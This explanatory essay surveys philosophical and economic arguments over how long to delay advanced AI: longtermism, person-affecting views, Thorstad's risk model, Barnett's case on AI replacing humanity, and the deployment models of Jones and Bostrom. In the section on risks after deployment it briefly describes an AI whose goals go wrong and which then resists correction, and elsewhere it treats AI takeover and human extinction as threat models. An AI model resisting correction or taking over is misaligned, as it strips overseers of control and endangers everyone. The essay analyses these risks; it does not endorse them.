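In practice the effect can be much the same as a steep discount. On their main estimate of 10^24 future people, $100 spent on AI safety does 40 trillion times as much good as $100 spent on bednets. Someone who accepted that ratio would still choose AI safety if bednets were a million times more effective. Vaden Masrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, objected that anyone willing to fiddle with the numbers could use this reasoning to "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever".

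The practical conclusion is narrower, however. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks, a small set of decisions and the value of spending a little more than the world does now. Greaves and MacAskill are themselves unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future.

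Delaying AI also differs from redirecting a donation. Greaves and MacAskill's argument relies on options that do no net harm in the near future, and a delay that kept a cure from dying patients might do net harm. If a year's delay lowers the risk by less than the 0.77-point threshold, favouring it means letting present patients die for the sake of people not yet born. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill defend it, does not clearly justify that.

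### Do possible people have a claim to exist?

Many philosophers hold that nobody has a duty to create a person because that person would be happy, but that it is wrong to create one who would be miserable. Pummer describes this view, called the procreation asymmetry, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. In his example, it would clearly be wrong to press a button that brings a man called Zeke into existence for 60 years of unbroken suffering.

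Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, explains this by arguing that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existing. Similarly, people should keep the promises they make but have no duty to make more promises in order to keep them. If Frick is right, nobody has a reason to create the trillions of people in Bostrom's calculation for their own sake.

*Against conditional beneficence* objects that Frick assumes the asymmetry instead of arguing for it, since he lets a possible person's misery count against creating them but does not let their happiness count in favour. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise his account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell argues that we generally have some reason to make the world better, and that it is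 better if excellent lives come to exist. This argument does not require anyone to have a claim to be created.

Person-affecting views also have trouble with decisions that change who is born. Suppose a government uses up resources, and people two centuries later live worse lives than the different people who would otherwise have been born. "Narrow" views permit this, because nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. "Wide" views imply that anyone who is going to create people should create those who would live better. Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that defenders of narrow and wide views must each accept one of three implausible conclusions, and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction this century.

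Although these arguments do not establish that a possible person counts as much as a living one, possible people need only a little weight to matter here. If each counted for a thousandth as much as a living person, the 10^14 future people in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate would still outweigh the present population 12 to 1.

### Tiny probabilities and huge numbers

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and you will save no one. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call the view that you must take the gamble fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail is if fanaticism is wrong.

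They reply that it is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something worse. Each gamble in a series might have a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the safe first option to the final long shot must at some point refuse a tiny drop in probability, however much the prize grows.

Whether or not the fanaticism objection succeeds, it applies more to individual donors than to a decision about deploying AI. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a $10,000 donation might lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. Supporters of a delay hope to lower it by whole percentage points, and wearing a seat belt to guard against much smaller risks isn't considered fanatical.

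A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 people to the expected future population, so a single remote scenario can determine the result. It is better to leave such scenarios out. With 10^14 future people, all on Earth, a delay that led to 63 million deaths would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.00006 percentage points. The case for caution therefore doesn't depend on humans settling space, though it does depend on humanity lasting a very long time.

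### Can anyone foresee the far future?

Nobody can predict what effects most actions will have in a thousand years. A shopping trip may change who is born, but this is as likely to turn out well as badly, so it gives no reason to stay at home. Greaves and MacAskill argue that extinction is different because it is permanent. Someone who prevents it has to predict only that there will be people in the year 10,000 and that their lives will on average be worth living, not what those people will do.

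Greaves and MacAskill consider a harder version of the objection, drawn from history. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would not have thought of promoting science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. People today may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on their best estimate, and that they can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of.

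This answer is reasonable for extinction but less convincing for delay, because a particular delay might not lower the total risk. Careful developers might stop while careless ones carried on, and humanity would face its other dangers for longer without the AI's help. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of about 1 in 22,000 for the risk that a pandemic causes extinction in the next hundred years, or about one in two million a year. That annual risk is more than 400 times the one-in-a-billion reduction that justifies a year's delay on Bostrom's reasoning. If an aligned AI would remove such dangers, then for a total utilitarian the main drawback of waiting is the additional risk in the meantime, and the lost time hardly matters.

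### The urgency of present need

Some people object to adding up benefits across people. They would save one person's life before curing any number of headaches, because no one with a headache has a complaint as serious as the dying person's. Spending on AI safety improves each future person's prospects only slightly, while a bednet may save a particular child. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with such views, and that its supporters would do better to argue against them than to try to accommodate them.

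The conflict arises when Greaves and MacAskill move from what would be best to what people ought to do. They rely on the principle, which Mogensen examines in *Staking our future*, that when the stakes are high enough, people's ordinary freedom to pursue other aims counts for little. They support it with examples such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One soldier makes very little difference to any other person's prospects, yet he may still have a duty to fight because so many people are affected. They concede in a note that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

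That concession matters for AI because a delay might do that. If a year of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%, each living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe falls by two percentage points. A patient who will die this year without a cure has more at stake than that. Someone who compares complaints one at a time might therefore side with the patient, even though the delay saves more lives in expectation. But the same reasoning would count against many ordinary safety rules, which impose serious burdens on a few people to lower a small risk for millions. The patient's complaint is also only as strong as the evidence that AI would deliver the cure in time.

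### If every century is dangerous

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) grants total utilitarians all their moral assumptions but disputes their arithmetic. He shows that reducing the danger to humanity can do less good when humanity is in more danger, though the opposite seems obvious.

Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

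*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it secures this century's value, *v*, and the expected value of all later centuries, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

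*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving the danger this century is worth half a century of human life, whether the danger was 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth one century. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to prevent, but also means that humanity will probably die out sooner even if it survives this century.

If existential risk stays at 20% a century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of five years. Bostrom's reasoning gave ten million years. That figure assumes that a civilisation that survives the present dangers will last for a billion years. To have even odds of lasting that long, it would have to keep its average risk below about 1 in 14 million per century.

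Future people still matter in Thorstad's model. If ten billion people live in each century, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives at a 20% risk, about six times the present population. A one-year delay that caused 63 million deaths would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.13 percentage points. This threshold is far higher than Bostrom's, but well below the 0.77 percentage points that apply when only the living count.

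Changing the assumptions helps less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth only half a present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth about five ninths of a century.

The most effective reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they learn to destroy themselves and before they learn to control their technology. The table gives Thorstad's calculations of the value, in present centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and then falls.

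| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the value can be very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts both. Growing wisdom seems unlikely to reduce the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology can create risks faster than this spending reduces them. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

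Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This possibility matters most for a decision about deployment. If an aligned superintelligence could keep every other risk very low for as long as it operated, getting alignment right would be worth far more than the value of one century. If no AI could do this, Thorstad's more modest figures apply. Bostrom's conclusion about delay therefore depends partly on optimism about what a safe AI could do.

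### If AIs replaced humanity

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks the argument from the size of the future fails for AI in particular. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth without any civilisation, but an unaligned AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. If its members were conscious and lived good lives, the future would still be full of value, and a utilitarian has no reason to care which species enjoys it.

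In that case the main losses fall on people alive today, who may be killed by an unaligned AI or die of old age while developers wait. Neither outcome leaves the far future empty, so the size of that future is no reason to prefer delay. Barnett suspects that many supporters of delay really care about preserving the human species, which is a different aim from maximising well-being. He doesn't rule out a utilitarian case for delay, but he says its supporters have to give reasons to expect an AI civilisation to be worse.

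This objection partly applies to Greaves and MacAskill, because they too expect that an AI that took over would create a large population. They infer that how well those beings live is important. Barnett asks why anyone should assume that the beings would live worse than humans.

One possible reason is that AIs might not be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple animal. He adds that many scientific theories tie consciousness to how a mind processes information, not to biology. This makes conscious AI plausible, but it doesn't establish that AIs would be happy. Animals evolved pleasure and pain under particular pressures, and an AI trained differently might feel neither, or might suffer. Even someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry has to count the suffering of the beings that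 deployment creates.

Another reason, according to Barnett, is that the AIs would probably absorb many human ideas about value from human writing. He also points out that few humans are utilitarians, and that people already breed billions of animals for food. His critics answer that some humans do want to create good lives, and that deliberate effort would probably produce far more well-being than AIs would by accident.

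A simple model illustrates their point. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If humans shape the future and each set gets equal weight, yours gets a thousandth. If an AI shapes it with values drawn at random from the million, the expected share for your set is a millionth. Barnett objects that human values also change from one generation to the next, and that AIs trained on human writing would not be a random draw. Both points are fair and narrow the gap, but they don't show that it is zero.

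Because the future could be so large, even a small difference in value between an AI civilisation and a human one matters. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 99% as much on average. A takeover would then destroy 1% of the value of the future, as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. On Bostrom's reasoning, avoiding that loss would be worth a delay of millions of years. If the AI civilisation would be worth 101% as much, the same reasoning would favour the takeover. Barnett is right that nobody can estimate this ratio, but a utilitarian need not be indifferent, because waiting gives people time to learn whether AIs are conscious and what they value. People could still decide later to share the future with AIs, whereas a takeover would be very hard to reverse.

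Barnett replies that this favours human judgment about the future and that people die during the wait. The deaths are a serious loss, but total utilitarians, whom his argument addresses, would accept them for even a small improvement in a very long future.

The comparison also leaves out what is wrong with killing people. Barnett agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people who died, but thinks it would not be far worse than the same billions dying of ageing over several decades. Most people would see a large moral difference between letting people age and knowingly deploying an AI that might kill them. Parents also choose to have children and usually hope their children will outlive them, while hardly anyone has agreed to be replaced by machines. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even a vast long-term benefit would not justify atrocities such as the Reign of Terror in revolutionary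 France. A longtermist who accepts such limits can't treat a happy AI civilisation as compensation for killing everyone.

Barnett gives particular weight to people alive today, and his case against a long pause rests largely on them. In one example, a ten-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. If AI would have prevented every death in those ten years, the pause saves about 82 million lives in expectation and loses about 680 million. The result reverses under other assumptions, for example if a single year of alignment research cuts the risk from 10% to 8%.

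## Growth, longer lives and extinction risk: Jones's models

Barnett's example of a ten-year pause counts only deaths, but AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for that wealth, and how the answer changes if AI also lengthens lives. A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. Jones does not say whether developers should stop. The risk that his imaginary planner accepts ranges from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the assumptions.

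### When to switch the AI off

Jones considers a planner who can run a powerful AI for any number of years and then switch it off. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption but carries a small chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, as soon as the planner chooses the number of years. If people survive, their consumption stays at the higher level forever.

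The planner needs to know what a year of life is worth. American regulators put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million. This value is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

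Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The first year of use adds 10% to consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is a cost of 6%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and the cost of the risk rises. The planner stops when

value of a year of life (in years of consumption) = growth / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10

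If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on.

This rule does not depend on the discount rate or the size of the population, because each multiplies the gain and the loss equally. A planner therefore stops at the same point however much they care about the far future.

The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. It is the same quantity as *η* in the Ramsey rule. Writing *c* for consumption as a multiple of today's, the welfare from a year of life is

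- 6 + log *c* if γ is 1
- 7 − 1/*c* if γ is 2

If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log *c* years of consumption. If γ is 2, it is worth 7*c* − 1. Both formulas give 6 today, when *c* is 1. The first reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today, and the second when they are 57% richer.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
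| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The one-in-three gamble offers only a small gain, even to a planner whose γ is 1. A 67% chance of a life worth 10 has an expected value of 6.7, only 12% above the current value of 6. If the yearly risk were 1.3% instead of 1%, forty years of AI would be worse than none, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

The result also depends on γ being very close to 1. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post about the paper, puts measured values at around 1.5. At that value, the same rule gives about eight years of AI and an 8% chance of extinction.

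Poorer people would accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But the risk falls on everyone, so whoever decides imposes their own tolerance on everyone else.

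### A single gamble, with and without longer lives

In Jones's second model, the planner either deploys AI permanently or never deploys it, and extinction happens immediately or not at all. Instead of guessing a yearly risk, the planner can calculate a risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which deploying is still better than never deploying. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year.

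If γ is 2, welfare can never rise above 7 a year, however rich people become. At a combined discount rate of 2%, a constant 7 a year is worth 350 in total. People fall short of 7 while they are still getting rich, which lowers the total to 325 with ordinary growth and 342 with AI. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is at least 325/342, or 95.1%, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9%.

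Now suppose AI also halves mortality, to 0.5% a year. More people live to enjoy each later year, so the combined discount rate falls to 1.5% and the future with AI is worth 458. The chance of survival then needs to be only 71% (325/458), so the cutoff rises to 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited growth | Unlimited growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
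| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

"Unlimited growth" means that consumption becomes infinite on the day of deployment. When γ is 2, even this raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, whereas halving mortality multiplies the cutoff by six.

Jones explains that deaths prevented and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth a whole year's welfare. From one person's point of view, a 1% chance of dying is equally bad whether it comes from cancer or from AI, so a large enough fall in ordinary mortality can make up for a large risk of extinction.

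However, Jones assumes an enormous fall in mortality. In his model people face the same chance of death at 20 as at 90, so halving it adds a hundred years to the average life. In reality an adult's chance of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years. If AI made lives a tenth longer, roughly the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's two forecasts for 2100, the same formula with γ at 2 would give a cutoff of 9.3%. The 29% cutoff depends on people living to 200, and whether AI could extend lives anywhere near that far is a medical question.

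### Why patience can favour the gamble

Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the future may or may not take fewer risks with it, depending on whether AI reduces mortality.

Jones's combined discount rate is pure time preference, minus the birth rate, plus the mortality rate. Births lower it because the planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year, so a larger population makes later years count for more. In the main case, pure time preference minus the birth rate is 1%. Jones then lowers this figure to −0.45%, keeping γ at 2 and growth unlimited.

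| | Main case | Less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of all future years, mortality unchanged | 50 | 182 |
| Weight of all future years, mortality halved | 67 | 2,000 |
| Cutoff, mortality unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Cutoff, mortality halved | 30% | 91% |

If AI brings only wealth, a more patient planner is more cautious. Ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off as unlimited wealth could, so AI mainly helps the generations who live before then, while extinction harms every generation. Giving later generations more weight therefore lowers the cutoff, which falls to zero with no discounting.

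If mortality halves, however, less discounting makes the planner accept a higher risk of extinction. The fall in mortality makes the future a third more valuable in the main case. With less discounting, it makes the future eleven times as valuable, and the planner will accept an extinction risk of about ten elevenths.

This second result comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same. With fewer deaths, the population then grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a thousand years it is about 150 times larger than it would have been. The 91% therefore mostly reflects the number of people who will live later, not the extra years of anyone who is ill today. It also depends heavily on the figure of −0.45%. At −0.4% the cutoff would be 84%, and as the figure approaches −0.5% the cutoff approaches 100%.

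Jones recognises the problem and offers another example to show that large risks can still be acceptable. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed time, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive, and a total utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. But a total utilitarian would accept the same risk to double births while leaving lifespans unchanged, which would do nothing for people alive now. On a person-affecting view, neither example justifies the risk.

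If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the harsimony post puts the cutoff between 8% and 52%, depending on how quickly the value of each additional person falls as the population grows.

A later version of the model avoids the 91% figure. Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of the paper, that this version discounts at one rate within a person's life and at another between generations. If people discount their own future by 1% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 makes a life a third more valuable, and the cutoff is about 25%. Every generation gains in the same proportion, so giving later generations more weight barely affects the result. Lecture slides by Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the same 25% and confirm that it holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero.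 This seems the better figure, though it still assumes that people live to 200.

### Deploying now, later or never

A risk cutoff compares deploying the AI with never having it, so it doesn't show that developers should deploy as soon as the risk falls below the cutoff. Jones points out that safety research may lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can go no lower.

Suppose AI would halve mortality, γ is 2 and the risk of extinction is 20%, which is below the 29% cutoff. Deploying today is then better than never deploying, but waiting a year is better still if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Choosing the best launch date requires a different model.

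In Jones's model of an AI that the planner can switch off, growth stops when the AI does. Houlden instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes the AI less valuable. If γ is almost 1, and AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. If γ is 2, the AI may not be worth using at all. When the future without it is worth 325, as in the single gamble, a year of AI brings extra growth worth about 2, which is less than the expected loss of 3.25 from a 1% chance of extinction.

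Houlden also models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% when γ is low, but in most cases it slightly reduces that value. A planner with a higher γ uses the AI only briefly, so making it safer adds little value, while the pause still delays the growth. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for a related calculation of the best length of a pause. With the corrected code, pausing is better in some cases. None of these calculations includes patients who die during the pause, so they don't measure the trade-off between present lives and future risks.

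### What living people would pay for safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should spend on making it safer. Its main estimates give no weight to future generations.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual American output per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, people could spend about 5% of their income each year to remove it. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

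Nobody knows how to buy complete safety, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk. Jones begins with a cautious guess that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. He multiplies this effectiveness (0.01) by a 1% risk and by the value of a remaining life in years of consumption (180), which gives spending of 1.8% of output.

His full model starts from a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety work can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because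 the risk was small or hard to reduce.

The 15.8% looks too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of such spending would cost each person about 1.6 years' income and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life an average person will have left in ten years at $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth about $25,000, less than half of a year's consumption. This draft, from March 2025, appears to mistakenly compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. If all ten years' costs are counted, the best choice under the main assumptions is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to justify its cost. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is doubtful too.

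The basic argument still holds. Spending 1% of American output for one year costs about $850 a person. At a value of $10 million per life, this is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about one in 12,000. If the risk is thought to be 1%, the spending would need to remove less than a hundredth of it. That seems easy to achieve, although there is little evidence about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

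In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little over half of this risk.

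Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety, would justify spending much more on prevention. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would also require people to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. They also think a policy based on the interests of living people would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one.

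This is a strong case for funding alignment research, but it does not show how long to delay AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, the deaths in an ordinary year cost $77,000 per person alive, and so does a 0.77% risk of extinction. The value of a life cancels out of the comparison, so the break-even point is the same as in a simple count of deaths.

### Risks that remain after deployment

In Jones's single-gamble model, if humanity survives deployment, the AI never threatens it again. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first circulated in 2025) allows the danger to appear later. An AI might start with good goals that become harmful as conditions change, and then resist correction.

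They describe disaster as a chain of events. Developers build an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, it takes over the important decisions, and its goals are either wrong from the start or go wrong later and cannot be corrected. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of disaster is 12.5% from goals that are wrong from the start and 6.25% from goals that go wrong later. The total is about 19%, and a third of it comes from goals that go wrong later.

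The planner in their model would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might refuse to develop the AI unless the risk could be eliminated. This changes only if extra consumption can raise welfare without limit, as it does when γ is 1. Their measure of welfare includes consumption and the survival of humanity, but not longer individual lives. The result therefore matches Jones's caution about risking extinction for wealth, and does not contradict the higher risk cutoffs he finds when AI also lowers mortality.

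The discount rate matters more for a risk that continues. Suppose AI leaves humanity with a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, so that humanity can expect to last a thousand years. If welfare is constant, a planner who discounts at 1% a year loses only about 9% of the value of a completely safe future, because most of the losses are far in the future. A planner who discounts at 0.1% loses half. Without discounting, a safe future has infinite value and the risky one is worth a thousand years, so no finite gain in wealth could justify giving up the safe future. But a completely safe future is not a realistic alternative, because humanity faces other dangers. If those dangers came to 0.2% a year and an AI reduced the total risk to 0.1%, a planner who doesn't discount would want the AI.

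### Is extinction worse than the same number of deaths?

At the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones raises a doubt about his own method. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that counting it as worse could lower the cutoffs.

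Someone who cares only about people alive today can defend treating the two alike, since both mean 820 million expected deaths. On an impersonal view, the equivalence is harder to accept. It holds in Jones's model because the population grows at a fixed rate, so if a tenth of humanity dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller too. Real populations can recover from a disaster, but not from extinction. Similarly, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that having children can partly or fully offset the risk that individuals die, but that nothing offsets the risk that everyone does. They also find that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

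In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's spending estimates, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) suggests that societies may not behave as though extinction were especially bad. Over ten years, the United States spent at most about $3 billion on protection from asteroids. By her rough estimate, this lowered by 12 in a million the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population in the following decade. That is about $750,000 for each expected American life saved, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life.

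This does not show that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries are tempted to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. The temptation may be stronger with AI, because a country that accepts more risk can also get richer sooner. Her evidence is therefore more useful for predicting government policy than for deciding what that policy should be.

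How much extra weight extinction deserves is a moral question, but any extra weight lowers the risk cutoff in Jones's models. Suppose the end of humanity counts as an additional loss as large as the entire value of the future without AI. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff then falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if AI brings only wealth, and from 29% to 17% if it also doubles the length of life.

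## Deployment as risky surgery: Bostrom's argument of 2026

Jones's risk cutoffs cannot be used to decide when to launch an AI. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how long developers should wait if only people now alive count. In most of the cases he tries, the best wait is under ten years, and often it is best not to wait at all, even when the AI might well kill everyone.

### The patient and the surgeon

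Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. Surgery makes him much more likely to die that day, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. He may also do better to wait, if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available and he can survive until then. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who refuses to play stays safe, whereas people without superintelligence will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

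Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. This is true of everyone now alive, but people who die of old age usually leave others behind, while an AI that killed everyone would leave no one.

The patient in the analogy is also much sicker than most people. The world's median age is a little over 30, so the typical person facing the operation is a fairly healthy adult with decades to live. This difference considerably affects how long it is worth waiting.

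### Forty years or 1,400

The first model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year and never aged would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

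(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97.1%

Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported in November that he still thought advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. The number is an estimate of how long people would live if they stopped ageing, not evidence that AI can stop ageing or of how soon it could.

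The cutoff depends heavily on that assumption. Bostrom also considers an AI that adds only 20 years, giving people 60 more years instead of 40, which lowers the cutoff to 33%. The same formula gives 20% if the AI adds ten years, which is the difference between the Forecasting Research Institute's two forecasts for 2100. The cutoff rises if life also gets better. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, a gain of 20 years justifies a risk of up to 67%.

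### When to stop waiting

In the second model, developers can choose the launch date, and safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best date depends on three rates:

- *m*0, people's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%
- *m*1, their yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%
- *r*, the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines.

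Suppose the risk is now *p*, and consider what each person gains and loses from a little more waiting, measured per year of delay. The risk falls by *r* × *p*, and each unit of risk removed saves a life expectancy of 1/*m*1. The person also lives through the waiting time itself, which is worth one year. Against this, there is a chance *m*0 of dying before the launch and so missing a future worth (1 − *p*)/*m*1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

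*r* × *p*/*m*1 + 1 > *m*0 × (1 − *p*)/*m*1

Multiplying by *m*1 and collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule. Developers should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*0 − *m*1) / (*m*0 + *r*)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. As a continuous rate, *r* is then 0.105, and the rule gives a launch threshold of 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. The best wait is about eight months, the time the risk takes to fall that far. Developers would then launch a system with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

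The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom calculates in this way.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

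Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch. If research achieves almost nothing, there is little to wait for, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, the AI is soon safe enough to launch. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and research is slow but not useless. At an initial risk of 99%, for example, it is 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 58 years if it falls by 0.1%.

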